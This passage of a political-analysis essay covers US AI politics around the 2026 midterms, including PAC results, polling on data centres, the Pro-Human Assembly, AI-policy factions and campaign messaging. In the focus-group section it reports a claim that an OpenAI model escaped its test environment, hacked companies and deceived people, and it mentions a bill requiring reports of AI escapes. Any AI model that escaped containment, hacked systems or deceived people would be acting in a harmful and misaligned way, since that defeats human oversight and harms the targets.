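Leading the Future kept a prominent opponent, Bores, out of the seat, but the winner held a similar position, so the result is weak evidence of what Democratic voters think about regulating AI. It also doesn't show that money decides elections, because more outside money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

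Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The campaign was meant to frighten lawmakers away from regulation, but it may have made accepting the industry's help riskier for them.

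### Why the Democratic wave makes the results hard to interpret

On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

A large national swing can hide the effect of any single issue. Suppose a Democrat lost a district by 4 points in 2024, and the margin then moved 8 points towards Democrats everywhere. The Democrat would win by 4 points without mentioning AI, or by 5 if attacking data centres added a point. Because the Democrat would win either way, a list of winners can't show whether the message helped.

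Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 out of 17 for Public First. But Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, which can inflate a success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election. The most surprising loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham there after calling her "Data Center Darline".

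All five candidates that Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost, as did all six that Tomorrow Together opposed. Gage counts this as 11 out of 11, but Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so there were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine already had a 90% chance of losing, all of them would lose about 39% of the time (0.9⁹) even if the groups had spent nothing. A national wave also affected all their races, which makes it even more likely that all nine would lose together. The tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat, so the wave can't explain his defeat. His loss is the best evidence that Guardrails Alliance made a difference, though it is only one race.

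Public First's results in 2026 also suggest that a candidate's party affected the outcome. Its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while most of its Republicans lost, although it backed them all for the same reason. In Florida's 25th district, safety advocates at Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. He lost to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, whom the industry's network, Leading the Future, had backed in his primary.

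AI might still have contributed to the wave. Testing this would mean comparing Democrats who campaigned against AI companies with similar Democrats who did not. The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites a rough comparison by Adam Kovacevich, a Democrat who founded a technology-industry group, which found that Democratic candidates for governor who didn't support data-centre bans did better than those who did. This is only weak evidence against an AI effect, because there were few such races and the states differ in many other ways.

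### What voters said about AI

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The share was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters what had driven their votes, AI came last with 1%, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

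Both can be right, because voters can call several issues "major" if a poll asks about each one, but few would put AI above the economy. Cygnal's respondents did care about AI, since they named AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. The 26-point gap in the NBC poll therefore measures a difference in how relevant people thought AI was to their vote. Republicans who feared AI but voted for their party anyway had little reason to call it a major factor.

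The votes on data centres provide clearer evidence, because people could oppose a project without voting for a Democrat. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. These places were not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where many people already object to a project. But in a national survey in August 2026, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans also opposed building data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

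Trump strongly supported building data centres, and said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should go without one. Half of Republicans opposed them anyway, which is evidence against the idea that voters simply follow their party's leaders. People can see a building and read an electricity bill for themselves, so they may need less guidance from their party on data centres than on superintelligence. For the same reason, the ballot measures are weak evidence of how much people fear AI. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

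In the August survey, opponents of data centres were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the issue helped Democrats. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have picked up the party's view of data centres from its advertisements.

### What the new Congress plans

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so they will be able to call hearings and demand documents without Republican help. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

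Passing new laws will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need two-thirds of each house to override him, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump wrote after the elections that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

Democrats disagree about which AI measures to pass. Yassamin Ansari, a representative from Arizona, wants to start with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Greg Casar supports her. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington proposes safety standards and independent audits before a model's release.

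Republicans are most likely to join Democrats on measures that protect consumers or restrict China. On November 9, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that would protect households from some of the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support adding chip export limits to the defence bill. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

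Pre-emption of state AI laws could now divide the parties more sharply than it did in 2025. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would set federal rules for AI developers and limit state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) called it one of a growing number of such plans. After the elections, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte has not accepted the change, and she may go ahead without him. Republicans in Congress would then have to choose between Trump's position and that of state legislators such as Fiefia.

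## The claim that AI safety fits no existing political programme

Campaigners against AI risk often say that AI safety belongs to neither left nor right. They can mean three different things:

- Neither party's voters own the concern, because Democrats and Republicans share it.
- No ideology's principles lead to the full set of safety measures that campaigners want.
- No existing party can hold together the people who support those measures.

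Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. For example, voters in both parties could fear AI equally while their representatives never agreed on a bill.

### Whose voters are worried?

Democrats are now only slightly more worried than Republicans on general questions about harm from AI. For its *New Poll* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19–20. It found that majorities in both parties wanted to keep AI under human control.

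Respondents chose between two descriptions of AI's future. In one, humans stay in charge, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies are held responsible for the harm they cause. In the other, AI progresses fast, governments avoid heavy rules and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, including 89% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73% of Trump's. The 16-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it reflects a real difference between the two groups, but only 14% of Trump voters preferred the fast option.

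The wording helped the winning option, which offered several popular things at once, and neither description, as FLI summarises them, mentioned China or the downsides of going slower. In a separate question, 69% agreed that superintelligence should stay prohibited until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Only 9% disagreed.

Voters in both parties share a general unease about AI, but neither party's voters have made preventing human extinction their cause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

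### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, nearly 300 people attended the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event FLI held in Washington. According to Scripps News, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke back to back. Other speakers included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the head of a teachers' union and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

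FLI built the event around the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which sets out 33 principles under five headings:

- **Keeping humans in charge.** Powerful systems need an off-switch, and nobody should build superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.
- **Avoiding concentration of power.** AI companies should get no monopolies or bailouts, and the public should share broadly in the gains.
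- **Protecting the human experience.** AI should not replace family, friends or faith communities, and companies should test chatbots for harm to mental health before release.
- **Human agency and liberty.** People should control their personal data, AI must not curtail speech or religious practice, and no AI system should become a legal person.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** Developers should be liable for defects, and some executives should face criminal penalties.

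A coalition drafted the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). The organisations behind it include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Its endorsers include Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Meredith Whittaker, who in 2023 had called existential risk a ghost story. Bannon and Beck had also signed an earlier FLI statement against superintelligence, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*.

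At the Assembly, Sanders and Bannon agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous, that Washington is moving too slowly and that a few very rich people have too much power over the technology. "Regulating AI is not a progressive issue. It is not a conservative issue," Sanders said (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). But the two disagreed about nearly everything a government would have to do next.

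| | Sanders | Bannon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should act | Congress, followed by binding international rules | Trump, by executive action |
| Advanced AI | An immediate pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | A slower pace and a national regulator |
| China | A treaty to pause development | No chips, technology or knowledge for China, and no Chinese nationals in American laboratories |

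The declaration could attract both men partly because it leaves these questions open. It doesn't mention China, or whether federal rules should override state ones. Its condition on superintelligence is also looser than the permanent ban that Sanders and Greg Casar propose. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, which helps Bannon because one principle says that decisions about how AI transforms society need democratic support and not "unilateral corporate or government decree". An executive order is largely unilateral, even if he could reply that voters elected the president who issues it.

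Other participants have their own bills. Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, wants one federal rulebook that would also require the government to collect reports of AI systems escaping control. Clarksville Online's *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) names the Institute for Family Studies among its supporters. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who also spoke at the Assembly, co-wrote the draft bill that would limit state AI laws for three years. More than 130 groups have asked Congress to reject that bill, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. At least three of them, Common Cause, Public Citizen and Young People's Alliance, had endorsed the declaration and so share principles with people at the Assembly where Trahan spoke.

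### Could one ideology supply the whole list?

No single ideology easily leads to all 33 principles. A traditionalist has good reasons to protect family and faith from AI, but those reasons have little to do with monopolies. A socialist wants the public to share in AI's gains but may have no particular interest in faith communities. Libertarians can accept liability and privacy rights, but the declaration also calls for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system, which is close to licensing.

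The off-switch doesn't come from any ideology, because anyone who thinks a system might escape control, and would rather it didn't, has a reason to want one. Its supporters and opponents disagree mostly about what AI can do.

AI safety doesn't fit neatly with the principles of any one ideology, but few party programmes follow from a single set of principles either. If Converse was right about how opinions come to be grouped together, a party could still add AI safety to its programme.

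### Six factions and one line

Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people arguing about AI policy into six factions:

| Faction | Main belief or aim |
| --- | --- |
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance, while regulation protects large companies from competitors and helps China |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its developers need binding rules now |
| AI Ethics | Society should deal with the harms that AI already causes |
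| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI, not the technology |
| MAGA Populists | Big Tech threatens workers, children and local communities |
| Pragmatists | They work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns |

The factions use the same words for different things. Gage notes that to the AI Safety faction "safety" means preventing extinction, to AI Ethics it means preventing discrimination, and to MAGA Populists it means protecting children. To the Tech Right it often means regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A candidate who promises "safe AI" could please the first three factions without committing to any law that all three want. "Democratising" AI is just as ambiguous, since it can mean letting anyone download a model or putting models under public ownership.

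WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), an NPR guide, draws the boundaries differently. It separates "safetyists" from effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. According to the guide, effective altruists mostly fund safety work while safetyists carry it out and campaign, which is a difference in jobs more than in beliefs. The guide also describes a group that regards AI as a "normal technology", powerful but neither a utopia nor an apocalypse.

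A left–right line can't hold even three of these positions. If one line explained everyone's views, each yes-or-no question would cut it at a single point, with the people on one side saying yes and the people on the other saying no. Whoever stood in the middle would always agree with at least one end. But consider Sanders, Bannon and the Tech Right:

- The Tech Right is alone in wanting federal law to override state AI laws. Sanders and Bannon both opposed the attempt to do so in 2025.
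- Sanders is alone in wanting a treaty with China to pause AI development. The Tech Right wants the United States to win the race, and Bannon wants to cut China off.
- Bannon is alone in wanting to expel Chinese researchers. Sanders invited Chinese experts to the Capitol, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Elon Musk and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, fell out with Trump's base over hiring skilled foreigners.

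Each of the three disagrees with the other two about something, so none of them can be in the middle. Journalists often describe the alliance of Sanders and Bannon as a horseshoe, whose ends bend towards each other. The comparison fits their positions on state laws and data centres, but they disagree as much as ever about China.

### Danger and trust

Two questions sort the factions better than the left-right divide does. One is how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is, which should affect how drastic a measure they will accept. The other is whether they trust governments or companies more, which should affect who they want to carry out the measure. The placements below are rough.

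| | Trust governments more | Trust companies more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe is a serious possibility | Sanders, much of AI Safety | People who joined AI companies to make AI safer |
| Catastrophe is unlikely | Much of AI Ethics | Tech Right |

The table shows differences that a left–right line can't. AI Safety and AI Ethics both want government rules but disagree about which harms the rules should cover. A safety researcher at an AI company may fear the same outcome as Sanders and still think that careful developers offer better protection than Congress. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also belongs on the table's right-hand side. He told CNN in September that he supported guardrails but that companies, not Congress, should police safety, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

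Several factions still don't fit. Gage defines the AI Populists by the question "who has power?", so they could be in either row. Populists like Bannon distrust both technology executives and federal bureaucrats. A scale from trust in governments to trust in companies would put them in the middle, next to people who trust both. But someone who trusts both might be happy with the voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies, while someone who trusts neither would probably prefer lawsuits and local votes.

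Distrust of both also produces alliances. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Casar hopes to work with libertarian Republicans against AI surveillance. Child safety divides people in a similar way. Some campaigners want companies to check users' ages, while civil-liberties groups say this would make people prove their identity online. Gage notes that one of those groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter against age checks with Americans for Prosperity, a free-market organisation.

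The two questions also don't explain why Sanders and Bannon differ on China. Both think AI is dangerous and would use the government to slow it down, but they disagree about whether a rival country can be a partner, which is a question about nationalism. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay about political neutrality, predicted that the safety movement would split between nationalists and internationalists for this reason. The seven-country experiment also suggests that this question matters, since attitudes to international cooperation predicted people's preferences better than economic ideology did. But adding a third axis has a drawback, because a map with enough axes can fit any set of factions and then predicts very little.

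### Can a party hold the coalition together?

Republicans are openly divided. Trump called fears about AI a hoax in a string of posts the day before the Assembly. Roy, a conservative from Texas, told the audience that he disagreed with the president's claim that a strong leader was enough of a safeguard, and that free-market colleagues had "scolded" him for raising the subject. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* reports that he also suspected AI executives of wanting a monopoly. Two days later, *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026) reported that an AI "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had stalled in the Senate, and that Republican leaders were calling the alarm a political hoax.

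Republican sceptics also lack an agreed alternative. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* says their proposals are sometimes vague, particularly on jobs, because protecting workers from new technology raises awkward questions for Republicans. They do better when they propose specific limits on chatbots for children or on data centres.

Democrats are also divided. Gage points out that construction unions resist a moratorium because they want the jobs that data centres bring, while teachers' unions fund campaigns against the AI industry. Actors and screenwriters are mostly fighting over consent and payment for training data. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has not got them to agree on a single position.

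Still, American parties routinely hold together groups that dislike each other's policies. Construction unions and environmentalists have fought over oil pipelines for years without either leaving the Democratic Party. A coalition breaks up only if some members care enough about a disagreement to leave, and few voters seem to care that much about AI policy yet.

Coalitions are also better at stopping laws than at passing them. In July 2025, 99 senators could vote against a ban on state AI laws without agreeing on what the states should do. A new law needs an agreed text, and the Assembly's speakers disagree about what it should say. Even after the midterms, Democrats can't pass most laws alone, so for now Congress's voting rules mean that AI safety laws need support from both parties. The same is true of almost any controversial law, and it could change with the next election.

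### The case for staying out of other politics

If safety laws need votes from both parties, campaigners have reason to avoid annoying either. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* compares campaigners who also promote other causes to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how real the threat is if she has time to post about it, and those who dislike her views on housing will have an excuse to ignore her.

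According to the essay, campaigners can't avoid politics, because treaties and limits on computing power are political. It calls the politics that the goal requires "load-bearing" and all other politics "hobby" politics. It recommends three rules. Safety organisations should take no position on unrelated issues and, if they endorse candidates at all, should do so only over AI safety. People with public roles should keep their other causes to themselves. The movement should cultivate champions in both parties.

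The essay's main cautionary example is climate change, which became partisan in the United States even though everyone has an interest in a habitable planet. The essay gives three reasons. Industries that stood to lose money spent decades making climate action look like a left-wing cause. The left already liked the usual remedies, such as regulation and international agreements. And activists took up so many other causes that sceptical Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a package they disliked.

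AI safety has the same weakness, because regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and beating China sounds right-wing. However, activists control only the last of the three causes. Even if climate scientists had spoken only about climate, oil companies would still have had money to spend, and carbon taxes would still have put off people who oppose taxes. Keeping quiet about zoning is easy and may help a little, but it can't make licensing sound conservative.

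The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer is a more encouraging precedent. Ronald Reagan's administration backed it, and manufacturers of ozone-destroying chemicals came to support it partly because they could sell substitutes. AI companies could sell less powerful tools instead of superintelligence, which is roughly what FLI wants them to do, but investors have paid for something much more powerful.

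Campaigners also don't fully control whether others treat them as neutral. WVIA reports that after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

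Some campaigners think the movement is already too narrow. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. The commentator Anton Leicht answers that a broader movement would become an "omnicause", in which popular demands push existential risk out of whatever law passes. He also fears that it would waste the movement's reputation for expertise.

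Leicht's worry is reasonable, because a moratorium on one county's data centre or a law about chatbots for teenagers does little to stop a company from losing control of a model. But a bill that deals only with extinction has to win votes from people who rank extinction last. FLI's declaration includes both a condition on superintelligence and protections for children, so people who signed it for one have also endorsed the other, though they might not insist on it when Congress bargains over a bill.

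### The case for joining the left

Some effective altruists have argued the opposite, that AI safety can't stay politically neutral. If AI changes nearly every part of society, careful wording won't keep it out of party politics. In their view, resistance will gather on the left, because the industry's most enthusiastic supporters have aligned themselves with Trump and the left already distrusts big business and likes regulation. If safety campaigners stay away, a different anti-AI movement will grow there and sideline them.

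In a more detailed version of the argument, business owners will save on wages and manual workers will get cheap medical and legal advice, while AI will replace the educated office workers who tend to vote for the left. On this view, safety campaigners should therefore join progressive groups early enough to influence their demands. The argument assumes that AI spreads through the economy over several years. If a company went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a month, hardly any political strategy would matter.

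Some of this has happened. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws put his administration firmly on the industry's side. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) argues that the order clarified where each political faction stands. Democrats emphasised AI much more in the midterms, and most of the Republicans backed by safety donors lost.

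Other parts look wrong, such as the expectation that manual workers would welcome AI, since many of Trump's voters have turned against data centres. The industry's hold on the Republican Party may also be weaker than it looks. Leicht argues in *The Devil You Know* that the tech right gives Trump expertise, money and business ties, whereas the Christian right brings voters in states that Republicans need. A faction without voters has influence mainly over subjects that voters ignore, and voters now pay attention to AI. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies similarly complains in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Trump's main adviser on AI had interests "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

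One reply to the argument accepts that the left will oppose the industry, but concludes that campaigners' additional time is therefore better spent on conservatives. Progressives will vote for regulation anyway, and most bills will need conservative votes. This is a strong argument about how to pass a bill but a weaker one about what the bill should contain, because Democrats left to themselves might write a law about jobs and electricity prices rather than AI safety.

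A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that the AI safety movement's distance from the left caused the AI race. He says safety-minded people would have campaigned against AI companies instead of joining them if they had been more suspicious of the profit motive. The essay's author replies that most employees of these companies are apolitical people who like the work, and that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, though Sanders does not.

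Others would look to trade unions, on the left or the right, because unions have members who will feel job losses directly and are far larger than any AI safety group. Unions are promising allies on jobs, but they also represent construction workers who build data centres.

A movement can contain partisan organisations without being partisan as a whole, so the choice may be less stark than either side suggests. McCoy's job at Humans First is to run its left coalition, while the group also says it speaks for Trump's base. Its effort to represent that base has made little progress so far. Sources familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence at the White House.

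### One message for liberals and conservatives

Staying non-partisan is much easier if the same message works on both sides. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious looked for one in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story appealed to men and women of both ideologies. The story had four parts:

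1. AI already causes problems with jobs, data centres, children and privacy.
2. An OpenAI model has escaped its test environment, hacked other companies and deceived people.
3. In future, people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power, or AI could threaten humanity by itself.
4. Since the companies aren't taking safety seriously enough, the government should step in with specific rules.

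In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced these warnings with the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard of. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

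This fits the earlier research on who delivers a warning, since conservatives have little reason to identify with technology executives. But the tests are weak evidence. Engagious doesn't say who paid for them or how many people were in each group, and it describes no control group that heard a different message or none. In the second script, it also admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. These changes, or a different set of participants, could have produced the better result.

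Engagious also tested the script against an optimistic message about AI whose arguments it describes as weak. In September, voters heard the president call the whole subject a hoax, which is a party cue rather than an argument about health or food production. A better test would randomly assign conservatives to hear the Hugging Face story alone, the story followed by Trump's reply, or neither.

The proposed rules were modest. They included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a kill switch, tighter chip exports, freedom for states to act if Congress doesn't, and more local control over data centres, but no pause, ban or treaty. Participants in the first round supported the rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific rules better than "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government could enforce them.

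Some of the conservative men still raised China, worrying that nothing would restrain it if the United States regulated itself. Engagious says that most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which is closer to Sanders's answer than to Bannon's. The number of focus groups is unknown, however, so this may be the view of only a handful of people.
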